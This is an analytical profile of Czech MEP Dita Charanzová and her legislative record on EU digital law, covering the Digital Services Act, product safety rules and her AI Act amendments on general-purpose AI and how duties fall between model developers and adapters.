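# Dita Charanzová on EU AI Regulation and the Digital Single Market

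## Her career and her roles in the European Parliament

Dita Charanzová is a Czech politician and former diplomat who sat in the European Parliament from July 2014 to July 2024 and was one of its Vice-Presidents for the last five of those years. She worked mostly on the digital single market, the EU's aim that online goods, services and data should move between member states under one set of rules. She served on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) for all ten years. In that time the committee handled much of the EU's law for online business, including the Digital Services Act, which sets the duties of online platforms, and the General Product Safety Regulation. It also handled the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

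Charanzová had influence over EU digital law and saw AI mainly as an opportunity. She belonged to Parliament's liberal group, Renew Europe, which Liboreiro (2024) described in *EU Liberals dealt a new blow after Czechia's Andrej Babiš pulls out* as Parliament's traditional kingmaker. She tabled amendments to the AI Act, and in 2023 she told Parliament that AI was a chance and not a risk. Some members of her own group disagreed with her.

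### From the diplomatic service to Parliament

Charanzová earned a doctorate at the University of Economics in Prague in 2001 and graduated from Spain's diplomatic school in Madrid. She then worked as a Czech diplomat before entering the European Parliament. EU Monitor's *(Dita) Charanzová* lists her as head of the trade and development team at the Czech Permanent Representation, the country's mission to the EU in Brussels. In the first half of 2009, Czechia held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate and vote on EU laws. According to Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Dita Charanzová*, she led the Council's Trade Policy Committee during those months.

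She entered Parliament in 2014 from third place on the list of ANO, the party of the Czech billionaire Andrej Babiš. She ran as an independent and received 8,356 preferential votes. In 2019, still an independent, she headed the list and received 53,924.

ANO was an odd member of the European liberal family. It belonged to the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe (ALDE), then the name of both a federation of national parties and the group in Parliament that became Renew Europe in 2019. *Strange Bedfellows* (Hloušek and Kopeček, 2020) examined the ideological differences between ANO and ALDE and called their alliance "hyper-pragmatic". Charanzová fit in well with the liberals, and was a vice-president of the ALDE federation from 2018 to 2023. *Doubts over Czech election favourite ANO's future membership in EP Renew group* (Sybera, 2024) describes her as the most notable of the ANO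 members whose liberal positions had masked the party's wayward stance in Brussels.

In June 2023 she announced that she would not stand for ANO again, citing its conservative and nationalist direction. CNN Prima News' *Řekli ne ANO* ("They said no to ANO") included her in a list of well-known figures who had left the party and counted her among the most influential women in EU politics. ANO campaigned in the 2024 European election against the EU's climate programme and migration pact, and won 26.14 per cent of the Czech vote (European Parliament, 2025). Babiš then pulled the party's seven MEPs out of Renew Europe, Liboreiro reported, a year after Charanzová's announcement. Her stated reasons for leaving had nothing to do with technology, but they meant that she was not seeking re-election for ANO during her final year in Parliament, when the institutions settled the text of the AI Act.

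She left Parliament in July 2024 and went into advisory work. DGA Group (2025), a firm that helps clients "navigate and shape" policy, announced on 31 January 2025 that she had joined its Brussels office as a senior adviser. She later moved to the law firm Covington & Burling (LexBlog, *Dita Charanzová*). Covington's biography describes her as a non-lawyer who helps organisations anticipate and deal with EU legislation, particularly where digital regulation overlaps with consumer protection, trade and the internal market.

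In both jobs she advises paying clients on the kind of law she used to negotiate. She has therefore had a professional stake in anything she has said about EU digital rules since January 2025, and readers should allow for that. The same caution does not apply to what she proposed and voted for as an MEP, because she took up these posts only after her mandate had ended.

### What a Vice-President does

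A Vice-President of the European Parliament has no extra vote on legislation and no special right to amend it. The fourteen Vice-Presidents form Parliament's Bureau together with the President and five Quaestors (MEPs who look after members' administrative affairs). According to the European Parliament's *Parliament’s new Vice-Presidents and Quaestors*, the Bureau draws up Parliament's preliminary draft budget and decides on staff, administration and organisation. A Vice-President can also chair plenary debates in the President's place or represent Parliament at ceremonies.

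The vice-presidency is some evidence of Charanzová's standing in the Parliament. When she first won the post in July 2019, she told Renew Europe (2019) that she took it as recognition of five years' work on digital policy and consumer rights. MEPs re-elected her by secret ballot in January 2022, with 406 of the 680 valid votes; she needed 341. Hers was the lowest total of the nine candidates elected in the first round, but the other two Renew candidates were not elected until the second. Renew Europe held only about a hundred seats, so some 300 of her votes must have come from other groups. I would not take that as strong evidence of personal esteem, because the political groups try to share out the posts roughly according to their size.

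The President gives each Vice-President a portfolio. According to ALDE Party's *ALDE welcomes Zelenskyy’s party to the liberal family*, Charanzová's portfolio from 2022 covered cybersecurity, including the integrity of European elections, and relations with national parliaments. She also dealt with the French, Belgian and Luxembourg authorities over Parliament's places of work, and stood in for the President on North and Latin America.

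Her cybersecurity portfolio probably had more to do with running an institution than with making law, although it sounds the closest to AI of her responsibilities as Vice-President. Portfolios are responsibilities within the Bureau, which handles administration. The allocation for the following term, in the European Parliament's *Bureau Notice 11/2024* (2024), fits this reading because it includes a Bureau working group that combines cybersecurity with digital transformation and information security. The public biographies mention the responsibility but no particular measure she took under it. The laws that Covington lists among her achievements, such as the Digital Services Act and the Web Accessibility Directive, were all legislative files, and the Vice-President's office played no part in them.

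### Her committee work

She influenced legislation through IMCO, where she was her group's coordinator. The Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2023* (2023) compares this role to that of a ranking member in the US Congress. Coordinators negotiate which group takes charge of each law, choose which colleagues will work on it, and steer their group's votes in committee. They can therefore influence a law without being its rapporteur.

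She continued this work as Vice-President. In January 2024, she registered as her group's negotiator on two consumer proposals, one of which would close the EU's online platform for settling disputes between shoppers and traders (Charanzová, 2024, *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest*).

She was also a substitute member of the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, which Parliament ran from 2020 to 2022. Substitutes can take part in meetings and vote when a full member of their group is away. The committee studied AI and made recommendations, but could not amend legislation. Her membership shows that she was following the subject before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, though it doesn't indicate her views.

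### How a proposal becomes EU law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The proposal goes to Parliament and the Council, which must both agree on the same text before it can take effect.

Parliament's work on a proposed law starts in a committee, which appoints a rapporteur to draft Parliament's position as a set of changes to the Commission's text. Each of the other political groups can appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow the proposal. Any MEP can table amendments at this stage, and a contested proposal may attract thousands. The rapporteur and the shadows try to merge them into compromises that a majority will accept. The committee votes on the resulting text, which the full Parliament, called the plenary, can then confirm or change.

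Negotiators from Parliament and the Council next meet in closed talks called trilogues, with the Commission present, to agree on a common text. Parliament and the Council then each vote on the deal. For the AI Act, Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, the negotiators reached agreement that December, and Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024. IMCO and the civil liberties committee jointly led Parliament's work on the Act. Their rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, for IMCO and Dragoş Tudorache, from Charanzová's group, for civil liberties.

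Rapporteurs have the most room to shape a law. They write the first draft, propose compromises and lead the talks with the Council, but they need a majority to pass anything. A shadow rapporteur doesn't control the draft but takes part in the negotiations and can offer or withhold a group's votes. An opinion rapporteur drafts another committee's advice to the committee in charge, which must consider the amendments in that advice but can vote them down.

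An MEP with none of these jobs can still table amendments in committee, but an amendment in plenary needs the backing of a committee, a political group or one-twentieth of all MEPs.

These rules affect how much one can infer from an MEP's record. A committee amendment is good evidence of what its signatories wanted, even if it was not adopted. A vote on a finished deal is weaker evidence, because in practice members can only accept or reject the whole deal, and may vote for a law while disliking much of it.

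### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The AI Act regulates AI mostly according to its use, so the same image-recognition technique may carry heavy legal obligations in a medical device and none in a photo album. The description below covers the law as Parliament approved it in March 2024.

The Act bans a short list of practices outright. These include social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment), AI that manipulates people into serious harm, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans police from using live remote biometric identification (picking people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily data) in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

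High-risk AI systems are legal only if they meet set requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

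Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm or body that develops the system and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that a human can oversee it. They must also show that the system meets the requirements before they sell it. They can do this assessment themselves for most uses on the sensitive list.

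Some other uses carry only a duty of transparency. A chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, faces almost no new obligations. A few words in the lists and exemptions can therefore determine whether a firm faces the full set of high-risk duties or practically none.

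General-purpose AI fits this scheme badly, because a model that can write a poem, sort job applications and draft computer code has no single intended use to classify. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for it, but the final Act requires providers of such models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

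## Her work on laws for online trade and platforms

Charanzová wanted one set of rules for online trade across the EU's 27 countries, strong rights for shoppers and few new burdens on small firms. In October 2020, two months before the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), she told Parliament that the internet had flourished because Europe set "very basic rules" and then "got out of the way". In the same speech, recorded in the European Parliament's *Digiteenuste õigusakt ja siseturu toimimise täiustamine* (2020), she said the largest platforms must treat other companies fairly and take on more social responsibility.

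Her record mostly fits that position. She was strict about what a company must do once it knows something is dangerous or illegal, but reluctant to make platforms look for it beforehand. She also did more to spare small platforms than small manufacturers.

### From accessible websites to fair terms for sellers

Charanzová had the most control over two laws, the Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 and the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) of 2023, because she was rapporteur for both. The directive requires public bodies to make their websites and mobile apps usable by people with disabilities, for instance by adding image descriptions that a blind person's software can read aloud. The Commission had proposed covering only twelve kinds of public website, such as those for filing taxes or claiming benefits. The directive she negotiated also covers apps and applies to nearly all public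 bodies. It exempts public broadcasters and lets other bodies skip changes that would be a disproportionate burden.

She drafted IMCO's opinion on the European Electronic Communications Code, the centre of the EU's 2018 telecoms reform. The reform capped the price of calls from one EU country to another at 19 cents a minute before VAT. It also required governments with public warning systems to send alerts to mobile phones in a danger area. A price cap is not light regulation, but this one served the single market, since operators had been charging more for calls simply because they crossed a border inside the EU. The industry committee led Parliament's work on the Code, so she can take only part of the credit.

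She was her group's shadow rapporteur on three laws that dealt with obstacles to online trade. The geo-blocking regulation of 2018 stops online shops from turning customers away because of where they live. A Czech can buy a bicycle from a German website on the same terms as a German, although the shop need not deliver it to Czechia. The regulation on non-personal data, also from 2018, bars governments from requiring firms to store such data within national borders unless public security justifies it. The third law, from 2019, protects businesses that sell through platforms. A platform must normally give them 15 days' notice of new terms, explain why it has suspended an account and disclose the main factors that determine search rankings. Small platforms are exempt from the law's requirement to run an internal complaints system.

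### Liability and monitoring under the Digital Services Act

The DSA sets out what platforms must do about illegal content and goods. It keeps the main rule of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, under which a platform is not liable for illegal material that users post without its knowledge but must act quickly once it knows. The DSA adds procedures for reporting content and for appealing against removals. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of annual turnover.

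Charanzová's views are clearest in her amendments to the 2020 report in which Parliament told the Commission what it wanted from the law. She was shadow rapporteur, and Parltrack's *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2020/2018(INL)*, a page in an independent database of parliamentary records, lists 128 amendments from her. In one, she urged "great care" not to alter the principles of the E-Commerce Directive. In another, she asked the Commission to measure the effects of recent digital laws before regulating the same issues again. She also wanted regulations, which apply directly in every country, rather than directives, which each country must turn into national law, and the Commission chose regulations.

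Charanzová wanted platforms to be free to search for illegal content without losing their protection from liability. Under the old rules, platforms had reason to worry that searching would give them the knowledge that made them liable. She also opposed making such searches a condition of protection. Parliament's 2020 report took up her first point, according to Renew Europe's *Digital Services Act* (2020), and the DSA now protects platforms that investigate voluntarily and in good faith.

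She also defended the ban on general monitoring, which the DSA keeps. The ban stops governments from requiring platforms to check everything users upload. She argued in one amendment that algorithms cannot fully understand context, so filters that rely on them alone systematically remove legitimate content. When it was unclear whether content was illegal, she wanted it to stay up until someone had investigated.

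Charanzová wanted the DSA to leave harmful but legal content alone, because freedom of expression protects it. Stéphane Séjourné, a French MEP from her own Renew group, disagreed. In the October 2020 debate, days after the murder of a French teacher who had faced weeks of attacks on social media, he called for rules that covered harmful content as well as illegal content. The final law partly reflects both positions. It doesn't order platforms to remove legal posts, but the largest platforms must reduce risks to elections, public health and children, to which legal posts can contribute.

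Charanzová got less of what she wanted on trader checks. The rapporteur, the Maltese Social Democrat Alex Agius Saliba, wanted platforms to verify their business customers' identities to keep out fraudulent companies. Charanzová's amendment changed "verify" to "collect", and required a platform to update the details when authorities told it they were wrong. The DSA is stricter, requiring all but small marketplaces to make their best efforts to assess whether a trader's details are reliable and complete before letting the trader sell.

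The DSA also went further than she had proposed on algorithms. In 2020 she argued that regulators should focus on bias in a system's data or output "rather than on the algorithms themselves". She wanted the authority in the platform's home country to examine an algorithm only case by case, when a government had reason to suspect bias. The final law lets the Commission demand explanations of how the largest platforms' algorithms work and lets approved researchers obtain data from those platforms.

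### Targeted advertising and the protection of children

In the plenary debate of January 2022, Charanzová called the internet "a mirror of the best and worst of our society". She said it could not be perfect because the offline world was not, but lawmakers should still make it safer, especially for children. According to the European Parliament's *Πράξη για τις ψηφιακές υπηρεσίες (συζήτηση)* (2022), the next speaker, the German Green Alexandra Geese, replied that the internet was "a completely distorted mirror", because platforms earn more from posts that provoke anger and fear and therefore recommend them more widely.

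Geese had the stronger argument about recommendations, because a platform that ranks posts by how well they hold attention does more than reflect what people have posted. But Charanzová had said in the same speech that the giants must address the risks "inherent within their systems", so she was not claiming that platforms were innocent.

They differed more on advertising. Geese wanted to ban ads based on tracking people's behaviour, for adults as well as children. Charanzová's group insisted on a ban for children, but for consumers in general, Renew Europe's *Digital Services Act* (2021) asked only for a more transparent and informed choice. Parltrack's *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2020/2019(INL)* records that in her 2020 opinion on commercial rules for the DSA, she had likewise wanted platforms to monitor misleading ads through "voluntary measures". The final DSA came closer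 to her group's position than to Geese's. It bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, and from showing anyone ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data such as religion or health.

Her concern for children extended to physical products. Parltrack's *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2021/0170(COD)* lists an amendment to the GPSR in which she asked for safety assessments of internet-connected products to consider their effects on mental health, particularly that of children. Manufacturers would have to meet the highest standards of safety, security and privacy by design for products likely to affect children. The amendment was more demanding than her usual approach to platforms because it required companies to consider harm before anyone reported it.

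Other critics of the DSA worried about free speech. Mikuláš Peksa, a Czech Pirate MEP, objected that Parliament's text contained only "vague promises" on upload filters instead of a ban. He also feared that an order from one country could remove content that was legal in another, which would help governments that were becoming more authoritarian. Charanzová had noted in 2020 that countries disagree about what is illegal, but she did not address cross-border orders in her January 2022 speech. The final law limits the territorial reach of an order to what is strictly necessary, which reduces the risk Peksa described but does not eliminate it.

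Parliament approved the DSA on 5 July 2022 by 539 votes to 54, with 30 abstentions. Charanzová voted for it, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2022). Some in industry supported the law, including the German digital association Bitkom, which strongly welcomed the new framework in *Final vote DSA DMA* (2022). Digital-rights campaigners saw the law as only a start. *The DSA should pave the way for systemic change* (2022), a commentary in EUbusiness, celebrated the vote but called for alternatives to a business model built on surveillance. Charanzová had also told Parliament that the DSA was a first step, but she had not called for an end to that model.

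### Her votes on copyright and the Digital Markets Act

Charanzová, who opposed filters, had already faced the issue with the 2019 Copyright Directive. Its Article 17 makes sites such as YouTube liable for users' copyright infringements unless they make their best efforts to keep protected works off the site. Opponents argued that a large site could do this only with upload filters. On 26 March 2019, MEPs first voted on whether to consider amendments, including ones that would have deleted Article 17, and decided against it by five votes.

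Charanzová later corrected her vote on that request to "for", according to SaveYourInternet, which campaigned against the article and compiled the official records. A correction records what an MEP meant to do but does not change the result. She abstained on the directive itself. Twelve of the 21 Czech MEPs voted against it, including two of her ANO colleagues. Her abstention is consistent with doubts about filters, but her DSA amendments a year later are stronger evidence of those doubts.

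She was neither rapporteur nor shadow rapporteur on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which stops the largest platforms from using their position unfairly, for example by ranking their own products above rivals'. She voted for the DMA on the same day as the DSA, and it passed by 588 votes to 11, with 31 abstentions. Her earlier statements help to explain that vote. In October 2020 she said that her group had nothing against large companies that millions of people trusted, as long as they played fairly, and she rejected "artificial barriers" to foreign firms. She had also asked the Commission to keep single-market rules and competition rules in separate laws, so that nobody could accuse it of politicising competition cases. The DMA is a single-market law that works alongside competition law.

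### The General Product Safety Regulation

The GPSR replaced a 2001 directive. It sets safety rules for consumer products that have no EU safety law of their own, and fills gaps for those that do. Every product it covers must have someone in the EU who is responsible for it, even if a buyer orders it straight from China. Charanzová told Parliament in March 2023 that half of dangerous products came from China. Online sales accounted for 26 per cent of alerts about dangerous products in 2020, according to EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules*, a smaller share than the debate might suggest.

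As rapporteur, she sought strong consumer rights. Agence Europe's *MEPs’ compromise effort on proposed EU General Product Safety Regulation* reported that she wanted the regulation to open with the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before the science is certain. Her amendment added that authorities should apply the principle proportionately. The final law also lets consumers sue as a group and normally entitles buyers of a recalled product to choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. According to Parltrack, Parliament adopted it by 569 votes to 13, and it has applied since 13 December 2024.

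For small firms, she proposed practical guidance and direct access to experts, which would help them follow the rules but not exempt them. Like a factory, a one-person workshop must analyse the risks of its products and keep technical documents, and a small maker outside the EU needs a responsible person inside it. Charanzová said in a statement quoted by ChannelX that the law protected small businesses "without limiting consumer choice". This seems too strong, because some small foreign sellers may find it cheaper to stop shipping to the EU.

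### An unsafe toy on a marketplace

Suppose a trader in China sells a doll on an online marketplace and posts it directly to a family in Brno. The doll contains more of a softening chemical than the EU's toy-safety law allows. Separate rules on market surveillance already require toys to have a responsible operator in the EU. The DSA and the GPSR add duties for the marketplace and rights for the family.

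Before the doll goes on sale, the DSA requires the marketplace to obtain the trader's name, address, identity document and payment details, and to try to check them. The GPSR requires the trader to supply the manufacturer's details, the responsible operator's contact details, a picture and any safety warnings, and the marketplace must design its pages so that shoppers can see this information. Neither law makes the marketplace test the doll, but the DSA requires it to make reasonable efforts to check products at random against official databases of illegal goods. Charanzová's GPSR amendments only "highly encouraged" marketplaces to consult Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, before a listing appeared.

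If the parents report the doll, the DSA requires the marketplace to deal with their notice promptly. Once the marketplace knows the doll is illegal, it can lose its liability protection if it leaves the listing up. The GPSR requires it to handle product safety notices within three working days. If a national authority orders the listing's removal, the marketplace has at most two working days to remove it, as the Estonian Renew MEP Urmas Paet noted in the European Parliament's *Regolament dwar is-Sikurezza Ġenerali tal-Prodotti (dibattitu)* (2023).

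Charanzová told the same debate that marketplaces would have to remove every listing for a dangerous product and stop it from reappearing, whichever trader offered it. The adopted text is narrower. An authority can order a marketplace to remove identical listings for a set period, but the marketplace only has to search for what the order identifies. A permanent duty to keep the doll off the site would have been hard to reconcile with the ban on general monitoring that she defended.

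After a recall, the GPSR requires the businesses involved, including the marketplace where applicable, to contact every buyer they can identify. The business responsible for the recall must offer those buyers a remedy. Under the DSA, a marketplace that learns it has hosted an illegal product must also tell people who bought it in the previous six months who the trader was and how to seek redress.

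The family may still struggle to get its money back if the trader disappears and the trader's EU contact is useless. A marketplace that stored and shipped the doll can be the responsible operator, but one that only hosted the listing does not owe the refund under the GPSR. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat who followed the file for his group, said that naming marketplaces in the law was not enough and asked the Commission for a separate law on their duties. Christel Schaldemose, the Danish Social Democrat who had been rapporteur for the DSA, said that Parliament had only patched some holes.

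Charanzová replied in general terms that the regulation struck the right balance between protecting consumers and proportionality, while "keeping bureaucracy at a minimum". That is a reasonable defence of not making marketplaces inspect every product, but it doesn't explain why the family, rather than the marketplace that earned a commission on the doll, should bear the loss when nobody else can pay.

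## What she wanted the AI Act to require

Charanzová signed amendments to the AI Act that would have exempted researchers, small firms and the developers of general-purpose AI from some of its duties. The most important, amendment 404, would have put nearly all the duties for general-purpose AI on the firms that adapt it rather than on those that build it. A few of her other amendments would have strengthened protections, especially for private messages.

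### Her earlier opinions on robots and AI

In 2016, Charanzová was rapporteur for IMCO's opinion on civil law rules for robotics. The legal affairs committee was preparing to ask the Commission for legislation on questions such as who pays when a robot injures someone. IMCO's opinion, printed in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, dealt largely with the single market. IMCO said a robot should need testing, certification and approval in only one member state. It also called for a single set of EU rules for driverless cars and drones, "while avoiding overregulation in robotics and robotic systems".

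The opinion was firmer about safety. It called for product safety and consumer rules to cover robots in factories and homes, and for powers to order recalls at national level. It also called for people with robotic prostheses to have lasting access to repairs and software updates. IMCO acknowledged that machine learning made it harder to prevent discrimination and to explain decisions, but its main proposal there was more money for research into the effects on society.

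IMCO adopted the opinion by 35 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, so it is the committee's text, and we can't tell which lines Charanzová wrote. Parliament's resolution of February 2017 passed by 451 votes to 138, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. It asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some robots and, in the long run, a legal status as "electronic persons" for the most advanced ones. IMCO had asked for neither, and thought existing insurance practice might be enough for driverless cars.

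Her second opinion, on an industrial policy for AI and robotics, dates from December 2018. According to the Slovenian version, the European Parliament's *Mnenje Odbora za notranji trg in varstvo potrošnikov* (2018), IMCO adopted it under a simplified procedure meant for texts that meet little opposition. IMCO was an associated committee on the file, so its opinion carried more weight than an ordinary one.

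Parliament passed the resulting resolution in February 2019 by 572 votes to 54. The summary in *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* begins with the benefits of AI for "industry, health care, construction and transport". Her robotics opinion had listed the same four sectors in the same order. The resolution also called for a human-centred approach, in which AI supports people at work and at home. Neither resolution bound the Commission.

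### Her amendments of June 2022

Parltrack's *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 25 amendments to the AI Act, dated 13 June 2022. One added a reference to an opinion of the European Central Bank, 20 changed recitals and four changed articles. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble that guide how courts and authorities interpret the law but impose no duties by themselves.

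Three of her four article amendments were minor. One replaced "which" with "that" in the ban on social scoring. Another inserted "relevant" before "residual risk", and a third required the Commission to include start-ups and other small firms among those it consulted on technical specifications.

Her 25 amendments were also a small part of the total debated by the two committees, which Agence Europe put at about 3,000. Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 363 from Hahn, a German liberal who was a shadow rapporteur.

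The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) lists Charanzová among the signatories of at least 22 amendments, and the first signatory is always either Hahn or Tudorache, the co-rapporteur from her group. She probably endorsed most of these texts rather than drafting them.

Charanzová signed two competing versions of the recital on manipulative AI. Tudorache's version focused on systems intended to distort people's behaviour, while Hahn's also mentioned systems that had that effect. Her signature is therefore evidence of her general position, but weak evidence of the exact wording she wanted.

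The committees did not vote on these amendments individually. Nearly all were to lapse if the rapporteurs' compromise texts passed, which they did in May 2023. Some of her ideas appear in the final Act, but other MEPs had often proposed changes to the same passages, so she can claim only part of the credit.

### Lighter duties for researchers and small firms

Amendment 613 would have added to a recital that the requirements for high-risk systems should be reasonable and effective, "without adding undue regulatory burdens or costs on operators". Amendment 802 would have put a similar aim into Article 1, which sets out what the law covers. It listed support for innovation with a focus on small firms, including "the reduction of regulatory burdens". The final Article 1 keeps the support for innovation and the focus on small firms but omits the words about burdens.

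Amendment 802 also mentioned regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which firms test new systems before release. The Commission had already encouraged countries to set them up. Charanzová's amendment 720 added that governments should give the sandboxes enough money and staff. A sandbox without experts can offer a start-up little guidance. The final Act requires every member state to have access to at least one sandbox.

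Amendments 576 and 733 replaced the Commission's "small-scale providers" with "SMEs and start-ups", a broader category. The Commission's term covered firms with fewer than 50 staff, whereas an SME can have up to 249.

The difference mattered most in amendment 576, on credit scoring. The Commission wanted to exempt small-scale providers that built scoring systems for their own use, because so few people would be affected. The amendment would have let a lender with 200 employees score loan applicants without meeting any of the high-risk requirements. This is hard to reconcile with Charanzová's work on consumer rights, because an unfair refusal harms the applicant just as much whether the lender is large or small. The final Act has no such exemption.

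In Amendment 399, Charanzová proposed excluding AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The law would apply only once the research led to a product on the market. The final Act contains the same exemption and extends it to AI models. In Amendment 358, she asked for a definition of AI in line with international ones, such as that of the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), and the final definition is close to the OECD's. With a shared definition, firms that sell in several parts of the world don't have to work out separately in each one whether their software counts as AI.

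### Protections for workers, viewers and private messages

Some of her amendments would instead have made the Act stricter. Amendment 554 would have added the internet to the list of infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, whose AI safety components count as high-risk. The final Act covers "critical digital infrastructure", which is similar but probably narrower.

Amendment 563 dealt with AI at work, including for people who find jobs through platforms such as delivery apps. The Commission's draft already covered platform workers, and the amendment mainly narrowed the high-risk category to systems that make or materially influence decisions about workers. Software that only put interviews into a calendar would not have counted as high-risk. The final Act has a comparable exemption.

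Her amendment on AI-made content, 713, was also mixed. The Commission had proposed that anyone who publishes a deepfake should disclose it. The amendment required the disclosure to be "appropriate, clear and visible", but dropped the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI when the content is part of an obviously artistic or fictional film. Film-makers have a fair case for this exemption, since a notice would interrupt the film and few viewers would be deceived without one.

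Amendment 515 was much more ambitious. It called for end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, and for a ban on AI that violates the right to privacy in online communication. It rejected "any kind of general or targeted surveillance", whether by governments or companies. A month earlier, the Commission had proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. The amendment did not mention that proposal, but it would have called into question the use of AI to scan private messages.

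This fits Charanzová's opposition to general monitoring in the Digital Services Act. But the amendment's reference to targeted surveillance goes further, because police sometimes watch a particular suspect with a judge's permission. A court might have decided that such surveillance did not violate the right to privacy, but the amendment left that unclear. Tudorache did not sign the amendment, and the final Act contains no such ban.

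### Amendment 404 and general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI has no single use for the law to classify. Under Amendment 404, such a system "should not be considered as having an intended purpose" until someone adapted it for one. Its first provider would have to meet only the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness (working reliably despite errors and unexpected inputs) and cybersecurity. Whoever adapted the system to a purpose covered by the Act, and put it on the market or into service, would become the provider and take on the other duties.

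The first provider would also have to give the adapter all the "essential, relevant and reasonably expected information" it needed to comply, but would not have to compromise its trade secrets.

Eight Renew MEPs signed Amendment 404, including Charanzová, Hahn and Andrus Ansip, a former Commission vice-president for the digital single market. Tudorache did not sign it. The amendment concerned a recital, so it would have needed a matching article to create these duties, and none of Charanzová's four amendments to articles provided one.

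Suppose one firm, the developer, releases a general language model. Another firm, the adapter, trains it further to rank job applicants and sells it to employers. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, and because the tool profiles people, the adapter cannot claim an exemption.

| Firm | Duties under amendment 404 | Duties under the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; information for the adapter | Technical records; information for adapters; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training data |
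| Developer of one of the most powerful models | No extra duties | Also testing the model, assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity |
| Adapter that sells the hiring tool | All the duties of a high-risk provider | All the duties of a high-risk provider |

The adapter's position is much the same in both, but the developer's duties differ. Article 53 of the final Act sets duties for developers of all general-purpose models, but those who release a model openly don't have to provide the technical records or the information for adapters unless the model is one of the most powerful. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most powerful models.

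404 was stricter than the final Act in one respect, because it required accuracy and robustness, which Article 53 does not require of an ordinary model. The requirement might have achieved little, since the Commission's draft measured accuracy against a system's intended purpose, and under 404 a general-purpose system had none. A model might be accurate enough to suggest recipes but far too unreliable to reject job applicants, so without a chosen use an inspector would have had no obvious standard to apply.

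When an adapter changes the model itself, Recital 109 of the final Act limits the adapter's duties as a model provider to that change. The adapter in this example would therefore not have to document the developer's original training. The same recital allows small firms simpler ways to comply.

### Who should answer for a faulty model

The best argument for 404 is that the adapter knows how people will use the tool. It knows which jobs the tool will cover and what employers will see, and it can test the tool on realistic applications. The developer may have thousands of customers and cannot assess every use in advance. If it had to meet the high-risk requirements for every use, it might forbid customers to use the model for hiring, or charge everyone for the paperwork, including people who only use the model to help write poems. Making the adapter responsible also gives rejected applicants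 and the authorities one firm to pursue.

But some faults arise before the adapter receives the model. For example, a model might give lower scores to applicants whose CVs mention a career break for childcare, because of patterns in the text it learned from. The adapter can discover this by comparing otherwise identical CVs and may be able to reduce the effect with further training, but it cannot inspect the original data or rebuild the model. A weakness that lets applicants manipulate their scores with hidden instructions poses a similar problem. Each adapter would have to find its own remedy for a fault that the developer could perhaps correct once for everyone.

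The duty to share information in 404 solves only part of this problem. It would help an adapter that asked the right questions, but a developer could cite trade secrets when asked about its training data. Adapters also often have little bargaining power, especially if they depend on one of a few large developers. This is hard to reconcile with Charanzová's concern for small firms, because a start-up that built the hiring tool would have carried almost all of the compliance burden and the much larger company behind the model very little.

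Both firms should therefore have duties, but it is harder to decide how to divide them. 404 rightly made the adapter responsible for the hiring tool, but it required too little of developers on faults that only they can investigate.

### How ChatGPT changed Parliament's text

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after Charanzová and her colleagues had tabled 404. General-purpose AI was already on Parliament's agenda, but ChatGPT exposed a gap in 404. Millions of people used the system directly, without another firm adapting it first. If it gave someone dangerous medical advice, there was no other firm to take on the duties that 404 would have lifted from OpenAI.

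Parliament's negotiators responded with separate rules for "foundation models", large models that can serve many purposes. The final version, in the amendments of 14 June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024), would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy before release, and to examine their training data for bias. For the hiring tool, the original model's developer would have had to make checks as well as whoever adapted it.

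The final Act is a compromise between that text and the position of governments that wanted less regulation. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed to rely on codes of conduct for foundation models. The negotiators settled on basic duties for every general-purpose model and kept the duty to assess and reduce risks only for the most powerful ones, those with "systemic risk". A developer whose model passes the computing threshold must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose such risks.

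The developer of an ordinary model therefore does not have to look for bias against job applicants, but it must record how it trained and tested the model and explain the model's limitations to those who adapt it. These rules are closer to 404 than Parliament's 2023 text was, although 404 would not have required a copyright policy or a public summary of the training data.

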